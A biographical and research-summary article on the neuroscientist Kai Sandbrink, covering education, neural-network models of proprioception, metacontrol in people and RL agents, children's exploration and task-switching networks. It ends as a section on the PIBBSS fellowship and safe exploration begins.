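# Kai Sandbrink: education, research and path into AI safety

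## Education, posts and affiliations

Kai Sandbrink is a computational cognitive neuroscientist who builds computer models of how minds and brains work and compares the models' behaviour with that of people and animals. Most of the models are artificial neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI systems. Part of Sandbrink's work is in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems from doing serious harm. In mid-2026 Sandbrink was a doctoral candidate in experimental psychology at the University of Oxford.

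Many technical AI safety researchers trained in computer science. Sandbrink came to the field with bachelor's degrees in biotechnology, environmental engineering and mathematics, master's degrees in neuroscience and China studies, and some months of consulting experience. Sandbrink's later research draws directly on parts of this background, though other parts, such as an early paper on air pollution, have little to do with it.

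### Zurich, Harvard and Peking

According to Sandbrink's September 2025 *cv*, Sandbrink began two bachelor's degrees in 2012 at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, finishing biotechnology with distinction in 2016 and environmental engineering in 2017. The mathematics degree, also at ETH, ran from 2017 to 2022. It therefore overlapped with a master's in Zurich, a research stay in the United States and most or all of a degree at a Chinese university. During these student years Sandbrink also went on exchange to Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to *Kai Sandbrink*, an undated staff profile from Sinolytics, a later employer.

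The earliest paper on Sandbrink's *publications* page is an environmental science study of air quality forecasting in Hong Kong. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Time Series Forecasting of Air Quality Based On Regional Numerical Modeling*, with Sandbrink third of four authors, started from physical models, which forecast pollution by simulating the atmosphere over a whole region. Because these simulations can be well off at any one monitoring station, the team corrected their output with a statistical time-series model, of a type that predicts the next reading from recent readings and its own recent errors. They scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which weights large misses heavily. For daily averages over the next three days, correcting one widely used physical model cut this error by 14.3–21.0% for fine particles and by 47.8–49.7%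 for ozone. The correction worked less well at high pollution levels, when forecasts matter most, and for fine particles and ozone the team recommended going back to the physical models whenever the output exceeded the 75th percentile of past observations. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Long- and short-term time series forecasting of air quality*, describe a recent Hong Kong hybrid that looks very much like this one. They report that it did about as well one day ahead as a persistence forecast, which assumes tomorrow will be like today, and slightly better at two and three days. If that is the same method, the halving of the ozone error partly reflects how poor the uncorrected simulation was.

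Sandbrink's first recorded study of neuroscience was a master's in neural systems and computation, run jointly by the University of Zurich and ETH, which began in 2017 and led to an MA in 2020. Near the end of the degree, Sandbrink was at Harvard University (2019–2020) as a visiting researcher at the Rowland Institute and a research assistant in the psychology department. During this stay, Sandbrink worked on neural-network models of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they move.

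From 2020 to 2022, Sandbrink took the international master's programme in China studies at Peking University's Yenching Academy, specialising in law and society. In 2021, Sandbrink did two internships in Germany, one at the management consultancy McKinsey & Company in Munich and one at Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy that advises on China. At Sinolytics, Sandbrink researched Chinese policy, regulation and economic developments across several sectors for client projects. The title there was Associate, but the CV describes the post as an internship. The CV also lists Mandarin as a working language, along with English, German and French.

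There is little evidence that Sandbrink took the China degree to prepare for work on international AI policy. Sandbrink's publication list contains no paper on Chinese law or policy, and the evidence linking the degree to AI is a later personal statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. In that statement, titled *Kai Sandbrink*, Sandbrink lists better cooperation between East and West on AI safety and governance as an interest and mentions an affiliation with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

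### Oxford and Lausanne

Sandbrink began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in 2022. *Kai Sandbrink*, a University of Oxford departmental profile, describes the research as using deep reinforcement learning models to study human behaviour, and lists two supervisors.

Christopher Summerfield, Sandbrink's Oxford supervisor, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience whose group studies how people learn and make decisions. The group uses neural networks as theories of human learning and also studies them for their own sake, and Sandbrink's doctoral papers take both approaches. Summerfield's undated University of Oxford profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, also lists him as research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. Brian Christian, who wrote the popular book *The Alignment Problem*, took a doctorate under Summerfield over much the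 same period as Sandbrink and co-authored one of Sandbrink's 2024 papers. People in the group were therefore already working on safety questions when Sandbrink turned to them.

Wulfram Gerstner, the external supervisor, directs the Laboratory of Computational Neuroscience at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Gerstner's work is closer to biology. According to EPFL's *Wulfram Gerstner*, it covers models of spiking neurons (neurons that signal in brief electrical pulses), the rules by which connections between neurons change, and how those rules show up in an animal's behaviour. Sandbrink was a visiting doctoral researcher at EPFL in 2024–2025.

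Sandbrink's thesis work is about how people and neural networks judge how much control they have over events, and how they adjust when that control changes. Sandbrink and Summerfield gave a joint talk in Oxford on 16 May 2024, titled "Meta-training neural networks to control themselves" (OxTalks, *Kai Sandbrink*). Sandbrink also held a summer fellowship at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.

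Scholarship foundations paid for much of this. Sandbrink held a Werner Siemens Fellowship of the Swiss Study Foundation from 2018 to 2020, a Yenching Academy Fellowship from 2020 to 2022, and from 2022 a doctoral fellowship from Cusanuswerk, a German foundation, with an end date of 2026. None of these was a grant for AI safety, which may help explain how Sandbrink could move between such different subjects.

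It is uncertain whether Sandbrink has finished the doctorate. The September 2025 version of the CV dates it 2022–2026, but the final year was then a forecast. The last documented status is "DPhil Candidate", which appeared on Sandbrink's University of Oxford profile on 1 May 2026 and in the list of collaborators on the university's *Brian Christian* page on 6 June 2026. No thesis, defence or new post has been found since, but this is weak evidence either way because university profiles are often out of date and a thesis can take months to reach a public archive after the examination. The safest description is doctoral candidate at Oxford as of June 2026, with completion due that year.

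### The basic concepts

Four ideas recur in almost everything Sandbrink has published since the Zurich master's. None of them needs much mathematics.

An artificial neural network is a program of connected simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, are adjusted by training. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Take a single unit that forecasts tomorrow's ozone from today's ozone and today's wind speed, with weights of 0.9 and −2. If ozone stands at 60 and wind at 5, the forecast is 0.9 × 60 − 2 × 5 = 44. Suppose the true value turns out to be 50. The forecast was 6 too low, and training now shifts each weight by a small step in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies:

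new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

With a step size of 0.0001, the weights become 0.936 and −1.997, and the same inputs now give about 46.2, which is still wrong but closer. A large network repeats this kind of correction over many examples and many layers of units, and nobody has to write down the rule it ends up following.

In that example someone supplies the right answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) does without one: an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Picture a rat at a fork in a maze. The simplest RL model keeps one number for each turning, an estimate of how much reward to expect there, and after every attempt moves that number part of the way towards what the rat found:

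new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate for the left turning is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, finding food there (a reward of 1) raises the estimate to 0.55, and the rat becomes a little more likely to turn left next time. Finding nothing would instead lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.45.

Psychologists have used models of this sort for decades and have long known that they leave things out. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats build something like a map of a maze and use it to find the reward faster, which a list of turnings and numbers does not capture. Models of human learning raise the same doubt. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) point out that standard RL models use the same handful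 of running numbers to summarise all past rewards and to drive the next choice. They put neural networks inside the RL model to find out what the simple version misses. Sandbrink's own work uses a related method, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the short list of numbers and chooses the actions itself.

In *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) observe that deep RL networks can match humans on many complex tasks but settle on one fixed solution during training, and then adapt poorly when the task changes. This is a weakness of deep RL as a model of people, who cope with new situations much better.

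Meta-learning trains a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Applied to reinforcement learning (RL), it is called meta-RL. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often, when the better lever may differ from one session to the next. A network that has only learned to pull the left lever will fail when the right one is better, so it needs to learn how to find out which is better. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of the brain region of that name, shows how training can produce this ability. The network's weights stay frozen during each session of 500 trials and change only when the session ends. Within a session, the network receives only its latest choice and the outcome. But it is a recurrent network, meaning that its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next,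 so it retains a trace of earlier trials. With the weights frozen, the network can learn from trial to trial only through this activity, which forms a fast inner loop. A slow outer loop adjusts the weights between sessions and, over many sessions, favours networks whose activity does this well.

The levers also illustrate exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means choosing the action that already looks best, while exploring means trying an action to learn about it. Suppose the left lever has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls and you have never tried the right one. To exploit, you would pull the left lever. If you tried the right lever five times and it turned out to be dead, you would lose about three payouts. If it pays out nine times in ten, though, switching gains you 0.3 payouts per pull, or about 30 over the next hundred. With a hundred pulls left, the possible loss is small compared with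 the possible gain. On the last pull, information is worth nothing because you will never use it. How much to explore therefore depends on how many pulls remain and how uncertain you are, and a fixed rule such as "try something random one time in ten" ignores both. A meta-RL agent can learn a better policy without anyone programming it to explore. Across many sessions, networks that test both levers early and then settle on one collect more reward, and training strengthens whatever produced that reward.

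## Modelling the sense of limb position

Proprioception is usually understood as the sense that tracks where the body is and how it is moving, which is how people can touch their nose with their eyes shut. Sandbrink's first neuroscience paper, *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* (Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), examined whether it might also help the brain recognise actions, such as which letter a hand is writing.

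It is not obvious why a brain would need to recognise an action it chose itself. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife, found the idea plausible but asked for a better motivation. The published version gives two reasons. If something knocks the arm off course, the brain may need to work out what the arm is actually doing before it can correct the movement. It may also need a record of a successful action in order to repeat it.

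The research began during Sandbrink's stay at Harvard, and the paper lists Sandbrink under Harvard's Rowland Institute. The co-authors were Pranav Mamidanna, Claudio Michaelis, Matthias Bethge, Mackenzie Mathis and Alexander Mathis. The paper also lists EPFL as an affiliation, but Sandbrink's visit there came later. A preprint appeared in 2020, and eLife published the final version in May 2023. Sandbrink and seven others also wrote the Mathis group's DLC2Kinematics, which, according to its PyPI page, calculates speeds and joint angles from the output of the motion-tracking program DeepLabCut.

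### Training networks on a simulated arm

The method, task-driven modelling, starts from a guess about what a part of the brain does. Researchers train a neural network to do that task, without using any brain recordings, and then check whether its units respond like neurons. This has worked well for vision, where networks trained to name objects in photographs develop units that resemble neurons in the monkey visual system. If two networks have the same design and input but are trained on different tasks, and only one develops units that resemble neurons, that is some evidence that this part of the brain does that network's task.

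Unlike photographs, recordings of the signals that muscles send to the brain are hard to collect in large numbers, so the team simulated them. They began with 2,858 pen traces of 20 letters, all written by one person on a digital tablet. The other six letters (f, i, j, k, t and x) were missing because they took the writer more than one stroke. The team enlarged the letters from about 1 cm to 10 cm so writing them would move the whole arm. They made a million variants by changing the size, angle, slant and speed, and by placing the letters on 26 horizontal and 18 vertical planes around the body.

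For each variant, they calculated the elbow and shoulder angles that would carry the hand along the trace. They then used a standard computer model of the human arm to calculate the lengths of 25 muscles at each moment. The team used each muscle's length and how fast it was changing to approximate the signals from spindles, the sensors in real muscles that respond to how far and how fast the muscle stretches. Each example therefore has 25 muscles × 320 time points × 2 signals, or 16,000 numbers covering 4.8 seconds. The team kept 200,000 examples with smooth movements and set aside a fifth of them for the final test.

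Each network had to use these numbers either to name the letter or to give the position of the hand at every moment. The two tasks require different information. A letter is the same wherever the hand writes it, so a network can name it without tracking location. Locating the hand, in turn, doesn't require identifying the letter.

The two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Linear regression, which only takes weighted sums of the muscle signals, located the hand to within 1.72 cm on average, in a space of roughly 90 × 90 × 120 cm. Simple classifiers did much worse at recognising letters. When choosing between two letters, they were right 86.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They had particular trouble with "m" and "w". With all 20 letters, they performed poorly.

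The team generated 150 network designs, 50 of each of three types, and trained every design on both tasks. The types differ in how they combine information across muscles and over time. These were the results for the best design of each type:

| Network type | Letters named correctly | Average error in hand position |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles first, then time | 98.9% | 0.22 cm |
| Muscles and time together | 97.9% | 0.13 cm |
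| Muscles first, then a recurrent layer | 99.6% | 0.05 cm |

Designs that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, and networks with more layers generally did better. Because the same muscle signals support both tasks almost perfectly, the team could not tell from accuracy which task the brain's pathway resembles and had to examine the networks' internals.

### Preferred directions

Many neurons in the brain's movement and body-sense areas have directional tuning: they are most active when the hand moves in one particular direction, called the preferred direction, and less active the further the movement departs from it. The team tested each unit in their networks for this with a standard formula:

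activity = baseline + strength × cos(movement direction − preferred direction)

For example, a unit with a baseline of 20, a strength of 10 and a preferred direction of straight ahead has an activity of 30 when the hand moves straight ahead, 25 when it moves 60 degrees to either side, 20 when it moves sideways and 10 when it moves straight back. The team counted a unit as tuned if the formula explained more than 20% of the variation in its activity on movements they had not used to fit it.

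Earlier recordings from monkeys had shown that neurons' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle in the primary somatosensory cortex, the main area where signals about touch and body position reach the cortex. But most muscle spindles that respond to movement prefer directions along a single axis, which points forwards and slightly away from the body. The distribution evens out somewhere between muscle and cortex, and the team wanted to know which task would produce the same change in a network.

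Networks trained to recognise letters had many direction-tuned units, and in the middle layers those units' preferred directions were spread more evenly than in the muscle signals. Networks trained to track hand position had almost no direction-tuned units but many position-tuned ones. Sandbrink and colleagues took this as a sign that proprioception may serve action recognition as well as tracking the body.

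Networks with random weights had about as much directional tuning as those trained on letters, because the muscle signals are already directional and even random connections pass some of that on. Training on letters therefore preserved existing tuning, while training on position removed it. Letter training did spread the preferred directions more evenly. In the type of network that combines muscles first and then time, the difference from untrained copies was significant from the third of eight layers to the sixth, after which no tuned units remained. This comparison rests on five trained copies of one design, although the other two types gave similar results. Letter training also made each unit's preferred direction more stable when the writing moved to a different plane.

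The networks identified letters from information spread over many units, rather than with a separate detector for each letter. Even in the last layer before the output, no single unit came close to identifying a letter reliably.

### How far the resemblance goes

Networks can develop an even spread of preferred directions across their units in more than one way. In *Predicting proprioceptive cortical anatomy and neural coding with topographic autoencoders*, Grogan, Blum and colleagues (2024) used natural movement data to train an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and rebuild it without having to name any actions. Their model also reproduced the distribution of preferred directions recorded in monkeys. So when a network trained to recognise actions matches the recordings, this shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that the brain acquired it that way.

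The 2020 preprint predicted that neurons early in the pathway would still share the lopsided preferences of the muscle spindles, and researchers later found this in recordings from the cuneate nucleus, a relay station in the brainstem. This supports the simulated arm, but it is only weak evidence about action recognition, because untrained networks keep the same lopsided pattern.

One eLife reviewer rejected the main conclusion, arguing that finding the hand's position was too simple a task to represent the traditional view, and that a fairer alternative would have to estimate at least velocity as well. Both reviewers regretted the lack of a quantitative comparison with neurons. In their published reply, Sandbrink and colleagues softened the claim, saying that proprioception might do action recognition and that they did not mean it does so at the expense of tracking the body. They also trained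 new networks on position and velocity together. These networks also lost most of their directional tuning, and their remaining preferred directions were no more evenly spread than in untrained networks. They declined to predict neural activity, saying that they had modelled a human arm and knew of no recordings from single neurons in the human pathway.

The model also does not control the arm, which moves the same way whatever the network computes. A living animal's brain sends a command, senses the result and adjusts the next command, so its sensory and motor systems probably shape each other. The even spread in monkey cortex was found in animals that were actively reaching, whereas the networks received signals only from a passive arm. The team defended the simplification as a first step, since researchers often study vision without modelling movement, but a network that had to steer the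 arm might develop different tuning.

### Tests against recorded neurons

Alexander Mathis's group at EPFL later made the comparison that the reviewers had asked for. The first result came in a conference poster, *Action recognition best explains neural activity in cuneate nucleus* (Marin Vargas, Bisi and colleagues, 2022), which compared networks trained to recognise actions, locate the hand, or remove redundancy from the muscle signals. The networks trained to recognise actions predicted the activity of brainstem neurons in macaques significantly better than the others.

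The result reversed when Vargas, Bisi and colleagues tested more tasks, 16 in all, in *Task-driven neural network models predict neural dynamics of proprioception* (*Cell*, 2024). They found that estimating limb position and velocity gave the best predictions of neural activity in both the brainstem and the cortex.

According to the June 2023 preprint of that study, Marin Vargas and colleagues adapted Sandbrink's simulation to a macaque arm with 39 muscles and trained 350 network designs on each task, 5,600 networks in all. They then froze the networks and ran them on muscle signals reconstructed from the tracked arm movements of five monkeys. In some trials the monkeys reached for targets, and in others a robotic handle pushed the arm. The team used the activity inside each network to try to predict the firing of 159 neurons in the cuneate nucleus and 87 in the somatosensory cortex.

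For active reaching, networks trained on position and velocity together predicted the neurons best, followed by those trained on either one alone. Networks trained on action recognition did worse than untrained networks, even though they named more than 99% of the movements correctly. A likely reason is that training a network to name letters leads it to discard the hand's location, which these neurons seem to carry.

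The reason the poster suggested the opposite is less clear. It did not include the task that did best in the later study, which combined position and velocity. But in that study even position alone beat action recognition during active reaching, so differences in the networks or the recordings probably mattered too.

This is a serious setback for the 2023 action-recognition hypothesis. In the eLife paper, the networks trained on position and velocity were a control, and they resembled the cortex less than the letter-trained networks did. When a later team tested networks against real neurons, those trained on much the same task as the control performed best. The main evidence for action recognition had been an even spread of preferred directions, which was evidently a poor guide to which network would predict neural activity.

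The hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form, since the muscle signals contain enough information to identify an action and some brain area beyond those recorded may well use it. Naming handwritten letters is also only one form of action recognition, and the monkeys made only short reaches. In *Artificial intelligence meets body sense*, a commentary on the Cell paper, van Dyck, Bremmer and Dobs (2024) accept that estimating the limb's state is a fundamental goal of the pathway, but ask whether the findings would hold for larger and more complex movements. They also note that it remains unexplained why trained networks were not reliably better than untrained ones when the robot pushed the arm, even though all the training data had simulated passive movement.

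The Mathis group has since used the approach to study illusions. Vibrating the biceps tendon at around 100 Hz can make a person feel their elbow straightening while their arm is still, because the vibration makes the spindles fire as if the muscle were being stretched. In *Deep‐learning models of the ascending proprioceptive pathway are subject to illusions* (2025), Perez Rotondo, Simos and colleagues tested whether neural networks would make the same mistake. They reused the handwriting data from 2023 and rewrote the original code for a different software library. They trained networks only to estimate the state of the arm, partly because such networks had been among the best at predicting neural activity, so the study does not test action recognition.

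A network trained only on handwritten letters misjudged the elbow angle by about 21 degrees when the team tested it on fitness exercises. Adding exercises to the training data cut the error to about half a degree.

The team then simulated the vibration, which had not been part of the networks' training. On average across 20 networks, vibrating the biceps shifted the estimated elbow angle towards a straighter arm, as it does in people, with the largest effect at 100–110 Hz. Vibrating the triceps produced the expected illusion of bending up to 100 Hz, but above that the illusion reversed. The team suspects that the reversal comes from modelling only a handful of sensors per muscle, whereas a real muscle can have hundreds. Individual networks varied widely, and some showed almost no illusion.

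## Doctoral research on control and flexible behaviour

The agents in Sandbrink's doctoral research choose actions, unlike the networks in the proprioception research, and have to judge how much difference those actions make. Sandbrink and Summerfield introduce the problem with a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More time on court will help if the player lacks practice, but not if the cause is a high wind or an uneven surface. The faults may look the same either way, so the player has to work out how far the result depends on their own actions.

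In this research, controllability is how far an agent's chosen actions determine what happens, and metacontrol is estimating how much control is worth exerting and adjusting behaviour accordingly. In a 2023 conference talk, *Training neural networks to control themselves*, Summerfield argued that theories of the mind based on deep learning had left out this kind of self-regulation.

### Networks that estimate their own control

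The main paper on the subject, *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks* (Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield), appeared in the journal PNAS in March 2026. The researchers gave people and deep RL agents a task in which they had to learn from rewards while the controllability of their actions changed. The agents could solve it only if the researchers designed them to predict action prediction errors, the differences between the action an agent expected to occur and the one that occurred. Agents trained to predict such errors behaved much like the human participants. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also respond to such errors.

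Sandbrink and Summerfield had presented an earlier experiment at a conference in 2023, and they explained how it worked in their 2024 article. On every turn, the player either observes or bets. Observing reveals which option pays out but earns nothing. Betting can earn a reward, but the player doesn't see the result. The computer may also randomly change the player's bet, with a probability that is fixed within each block of turns.

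Suppose there are two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. A player who knows which is better earns 0.8 per bet on average and a player who guesses earns 0.5, so the knowledge is worth 0.3 per bet. If the computer replaces half the bets with a coin flip, the knowledge makes no difference to those bets and is worth only 0.15 per bet overall. In general:

value of knowing the better option = (1 − probability of replacement) × 0.3

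When the computer replaces every bet, the knowledge is worth nothing, and the player should never give up a turn to observe.

Sandbrink and Summerfield used meta-RL to train LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to hold information over many steps, on blocks with different levels of control. Networks trained on rewards alone failed to adjust their behaviour to how much control they had. The pair then added a single unit trained to predict the network's current level of control. The part of the network that chooses actions received this estimate along with the memory of the block so far. Networks with the extra unit adapted and performed much as people did.

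The same thing happened in a second task, where the player could also choose to "sleep", which increased their control. Here a player who already has plenty of control has less reason to seek more. Sandbrink and Summerfield also found that the two main patterns of variation in the memory layer's activity reflected the level of control in the networks with the extra unit, while the networks trained only on reward had no such clear representation.

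The difference probably arises because reward is a poor guide to which choices are good when the computer can randomly replace bets. If a good choice fails because it was replaced, ordinary RL makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Action prediction errors help the agent tell bad choices from bad luck. If the computer replaces 40% of bets with a coin flip, the coin will land on the intended option half the time, so an agent that can see which option it ended up with will notice a mismatch on about 20% of bets. It can estimate its control from that rate without considering rewards.

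This gives some support to the idea that brains have dedicated error-monitoring circuits because reward alone is too slow or too ambiguous a signal, but it does not show that such circuits are necessary. Sandbrink and Summerfield point out that meta-RL is formally connected to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence, so a different network trained for longer on reward alone might find the same strategy. In a related study, *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning*, Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) found that a sense of control helped RL agents when they had to switch between tasks that keep running, such as driving and changing the radio station.

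### Misjudging control

Psychologists have long suspected that people who can't influence what happens to them may stop trying, a response called learned helplessness. Someone who wrongly believes they have no influence might do the same. Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield trained some agents to overestimate how much control they had and others to underestimate it, then compared the agents' behaviour with that of people who had filled in transdiagnostic questionnaires.

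Such questionnaires measure traits that cut across psychiatric diagnoses. In one study by other researchers, *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, participants answered 209 questions from nine existing questionnaires, on subjects from social anxiety to alcohol misuse. Earlier statistical work had shown that the answers could be reduced to a few broad dimensions, including one combining anxiety and depression and another for compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts.

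The agents that misjudged their control developed abnormal behaviour, some of which resembled that of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. In the abstract of their September 2024 preprint, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield described the agents' behaviour as "matching" that of these people, but in the published version they wrote "partially matching". They also toned down their claim that error monitoring is important for judging control. The preprint presented this as a result of the simulations, whereas the published abstract treats it as the study's starting point.

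Even a complete match would not show that misjudging control causes mental illness, and the proprioception research had already shown that a match can be misleading. The team knows why the agents behaved abnormally, because it trained them to misjudge their control, but it does not know why the people behaved as they did. A person may stop gathering information because they think their choices make no difference, but they may also be tired or care less about the reward. Depression could also lower a person's estimate of their control, rather than the other way round. To test for a cause, researchers would need to change people's beliefs about control and see whether their symptoms changed.

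A high questionnaire score is also not the same as a diagnosis. In a separate study, *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, 28 participants had depression scores in the normal range and only nine scored in the two most severe categories. People with higher scores were more sensitive to controllability, but only when rewards were high. A general tendency to underestimate control would not obviously produce that pattern.

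### Observing and betting in children

Sandbrink used a simpler version of the observe-or-bet game, without the random replacements, in research with Eunice Yiu and Alison Gopnik, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley. The game separates choices that bring information from choices that bring a chance of reward. In most experiments on exploration, each choice brings both, so it is hard to tell which one a child was after.

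*Children Prioritize Purely Exploratory Actions in Observe-Vs.-Bet Tasks* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2023) reported that 56 children aged five to seven chose to observe significantly more than two kinds of algorithm did. The result was less clear-cut in *To observe or to bet?* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2024), which reported on 75 children and 60 adults.

In the larger study, a kind character and a mean one hid behind two doors, and finding the kind one earned a coin. Each player had 12 turns. For a third of the players the kind character was always behind the same door, for another third it was there 75% of the time, and for the rest it was equally likely to be behind either. The players did not know these numbers, but the researchers told them whether the game was always the same, sometimes changed or always changed.

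Players earn the most by observing very little. In the 75% game, a player who bets blindly on all 12 turns can expect 6 coins. A player who observes once and then sticks with the door they saw pay out has a 75% chance of having picked the better door. Each bet then pays 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 coins on average, or about 6.9 coins over 11 bets. A second observation uses up another turn but does not improve the next bet on average, because it either confirms the first or cancels it.

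The first algorithm knew the probabilities and calculated the best strategy. The second was a set of five neural networks that had learned by meta-RL across games with different probabilities. These networks always observed once, on the first turn, and then bet. People's averages were higher:

| How often the higher-paying door paid | Best number of observations | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
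| 100% | 1 | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.80 | 1.35 |

For both children and adults, the excess over the best strategy was statistically significant only in the 50% game, where observing is useless. Players also differed widely, which the averages do not show. In the 100% game, two children observed on every turn and never bet. They made 24 of the children's 47 observations in that game, and the other 23 children averaged exactly one, the optimum. Across all three games, 30 children and 25 adults never observed. Children observed more than adults overall, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

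The extra observing did little to increase people's earnings. Children won an average of 5.84 coins and adults 6.50, compared with an expected 6 from betting blindly.

The children and the networks differed most clearly in how they bet. After observing, the networks always chose the door with more evidence in its favour. Children did so 93% of the time in the 100% game but only 49% of the time in the 75% game, compared with 88% for adults. Yiu and colleagues interpret this as hedging, or spreading bets in case things change. But guessing would also produce roughly 49%. They argue that the children weren't guessing because, when estimating the odds at the end, the children distinguished between the games better than the adults did. This is suggestive, but only 43 of the children observed before betting, spread over three games.

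Memory may be part of the explanation. The team fitted an existing model in which players keep a running tally of evidence:

new tally = (1 − forgetting rate) × old tally + latest observation

In the model, seeing a reward behind the left door adds 1 to a tally, seeing one behind the right door subtracts 1, and betting leaves the tally unchanged. Players switch to betting once the tally is far enough from zero, and they need less evidence as the turns run out. The fitted forgetting rate was higher for children than for adults, so children may look again because they forget what was behind the doors. This explanation is tentative because the model fitted children's behaviour less well than adults'.

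### Switching tasks without overwriting them

In the metacontrol experiments, the agents had to adapt to different levels of control within one task. People also have to switch between tasks, where sharing knowledge can help or cause mistakes. Sandbrink and Summerfield's 2024 article illustrates this with a pupil learning Italian and Spanish. The pupil can use "casa" for "house" in both languages, but one who shares too much between them will get "dog" wrong, which is "cane" in Italian and "perro" in Spanish. The article discusses a model by other researchers that uses two networks to balance sharing knowledge against keeping tasks separate. One network learns simple habits, and the other pursues the current goal but is penalised for straying too far from those habits.

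Neural networks often fail to keep tasks separate. Training on a second task changes the same weights that held the first, so the network forgets the first task. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) showed how a network can learn to avoid this by itself. Sandbrink, Jan Bauer and Alexandra Proca met at a summer school and shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Ali Hummos of MIT directed the project. Sandbrink worked mainly on the theory and the link to flexible behaviour in animals.

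Their basic network has two sets of weights. Each set has a gate, a single number that determines how much the set contributes:

output = gate 1 × (result from weights 1) + gate 2 × (result from weights 2)

The network trains on two tasks in alternating blocks and receives no signal when the task changes. After each attempt it is given the correct answer, and training adjusts both the weights and the gates to reduce the error. The team made the gates learn faster than the weights and added penalties that discourage negative gates and keep the gates' total close to one.

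The mechanism is easiest to follow in the simplified version that the team used for its analysis, in which the right answer is (1, 0) in the first task and (0, 1) in the second. Leaving out the penalties, the two updates are:

change in weights ∝ gate × error

change in gate ∝ weights · error

The error is the right answer minus the output, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

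For example, a network that has already practised both tasks might have weights 1 at (1, 0) and weights 2 at (0, 1). During the first task, gate 1 is at 1 and gate 2 at 0, and the output is correct. When the second task begins, the output is still (1, 0) but should be (0, 1), so the error is (−1, 1). The update for gate 1 is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, so the gate starts to close. The update for gate 2 is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, so the gate starts to open. The error also pushes weights 1 away from the first task, but weights change slowly and the push weakens as gate 1 closes, so weights 1 are still nearly intact when the first task returns.

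A network without specialised weights can't switch in this way. If both sets of weights are (1, 0) and both gates are at 0.5, the same error pushes both gates down equally. Opening one and closing the other would not help, so the network has to change its weights.

Every network starts out roughly this way. In the early blocks, both sets of weights adapt to the current task. But small random differences make one set slightly better suited to one task, so its gate opens more when that task returns. That set then learns more of the task than the other set, which makes its gate respond more strongly the next time. The penalties on the gates do not favour specialisation by themselves, since two gates at 0.5 satisfy them as well as one open gate and one closed gate.

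For a network that has fully specialised, the team derived a formula for how much specialisation survives a switch:

specialisation = √(1 − ½ × (gate timescale ÷ weight timescale) × (1 − gate difference²))

Specialisation is 1 when each set of weights serves only its own task. Halfway through a switch between tasks, when the gates are equal, it falls to √0.5, or about 0.71, if the gates and weights learn at the same speed. If the gates learn ten times as fast, it falls only to √0.95, or about 0.97.

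Sandbrink and colleagues found that the network switched faster the more it had practised, as people did in an earlier experiment with two alternating tasks. A version without the faster gates and the penalties became slower with practice. Longer blocks also led to more specialisation, even when total training stayed the same. This is unusual because neural networks normally learn best from shuffled examples, whereas people can do better practising one task at a time. But the comparison with people is only qualitative, and another model could well reproduce the same trend.

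The specialised weights also helped with new tasks. After learning three tasks, the network quickly learned tasks that added two of them together, but the version without the special gates did not. The team also tried an ordinary two-layer network with no built-in gates. When the second layer learned faster and had similar penalties, it came to act as gates for the first.

Most of this evidence comes from linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, and from tasks chosen to have as little in common as possible. As a first step beyond that, the team added gates to an image-recognition network and had it alternate between naming handwritten digits and naming them under a scrambled set of labels. The gated network soon recovered its original accuracy after each switch, while the standard one had to relearn the task every time. A gated network with fewer sets of weights than tasks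 has trouble adapting, and one with more tends to spread each task over several sets unless training also penalises large weights. The network also receives the right answer after every attempt, whereas the metacontrol agents had to learn from rewards, so it is unclear whether gates alone would have solved the agents' problem.

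## The PIBBSS fellowship and work on AI safety

During a summer fellowship at PIBBSS, Sandbrink worked on safe exploration, the problem of how an agent can learn about the world without doing serious damage in the process. In Sandbrink's doctoral experiments, an agent that made a mistake lost a reward and could try again, but some real mistakes are final. For example, a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while exploring may not get another attempt. The fellowship project led to two papers in 2024.

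### The fellowship

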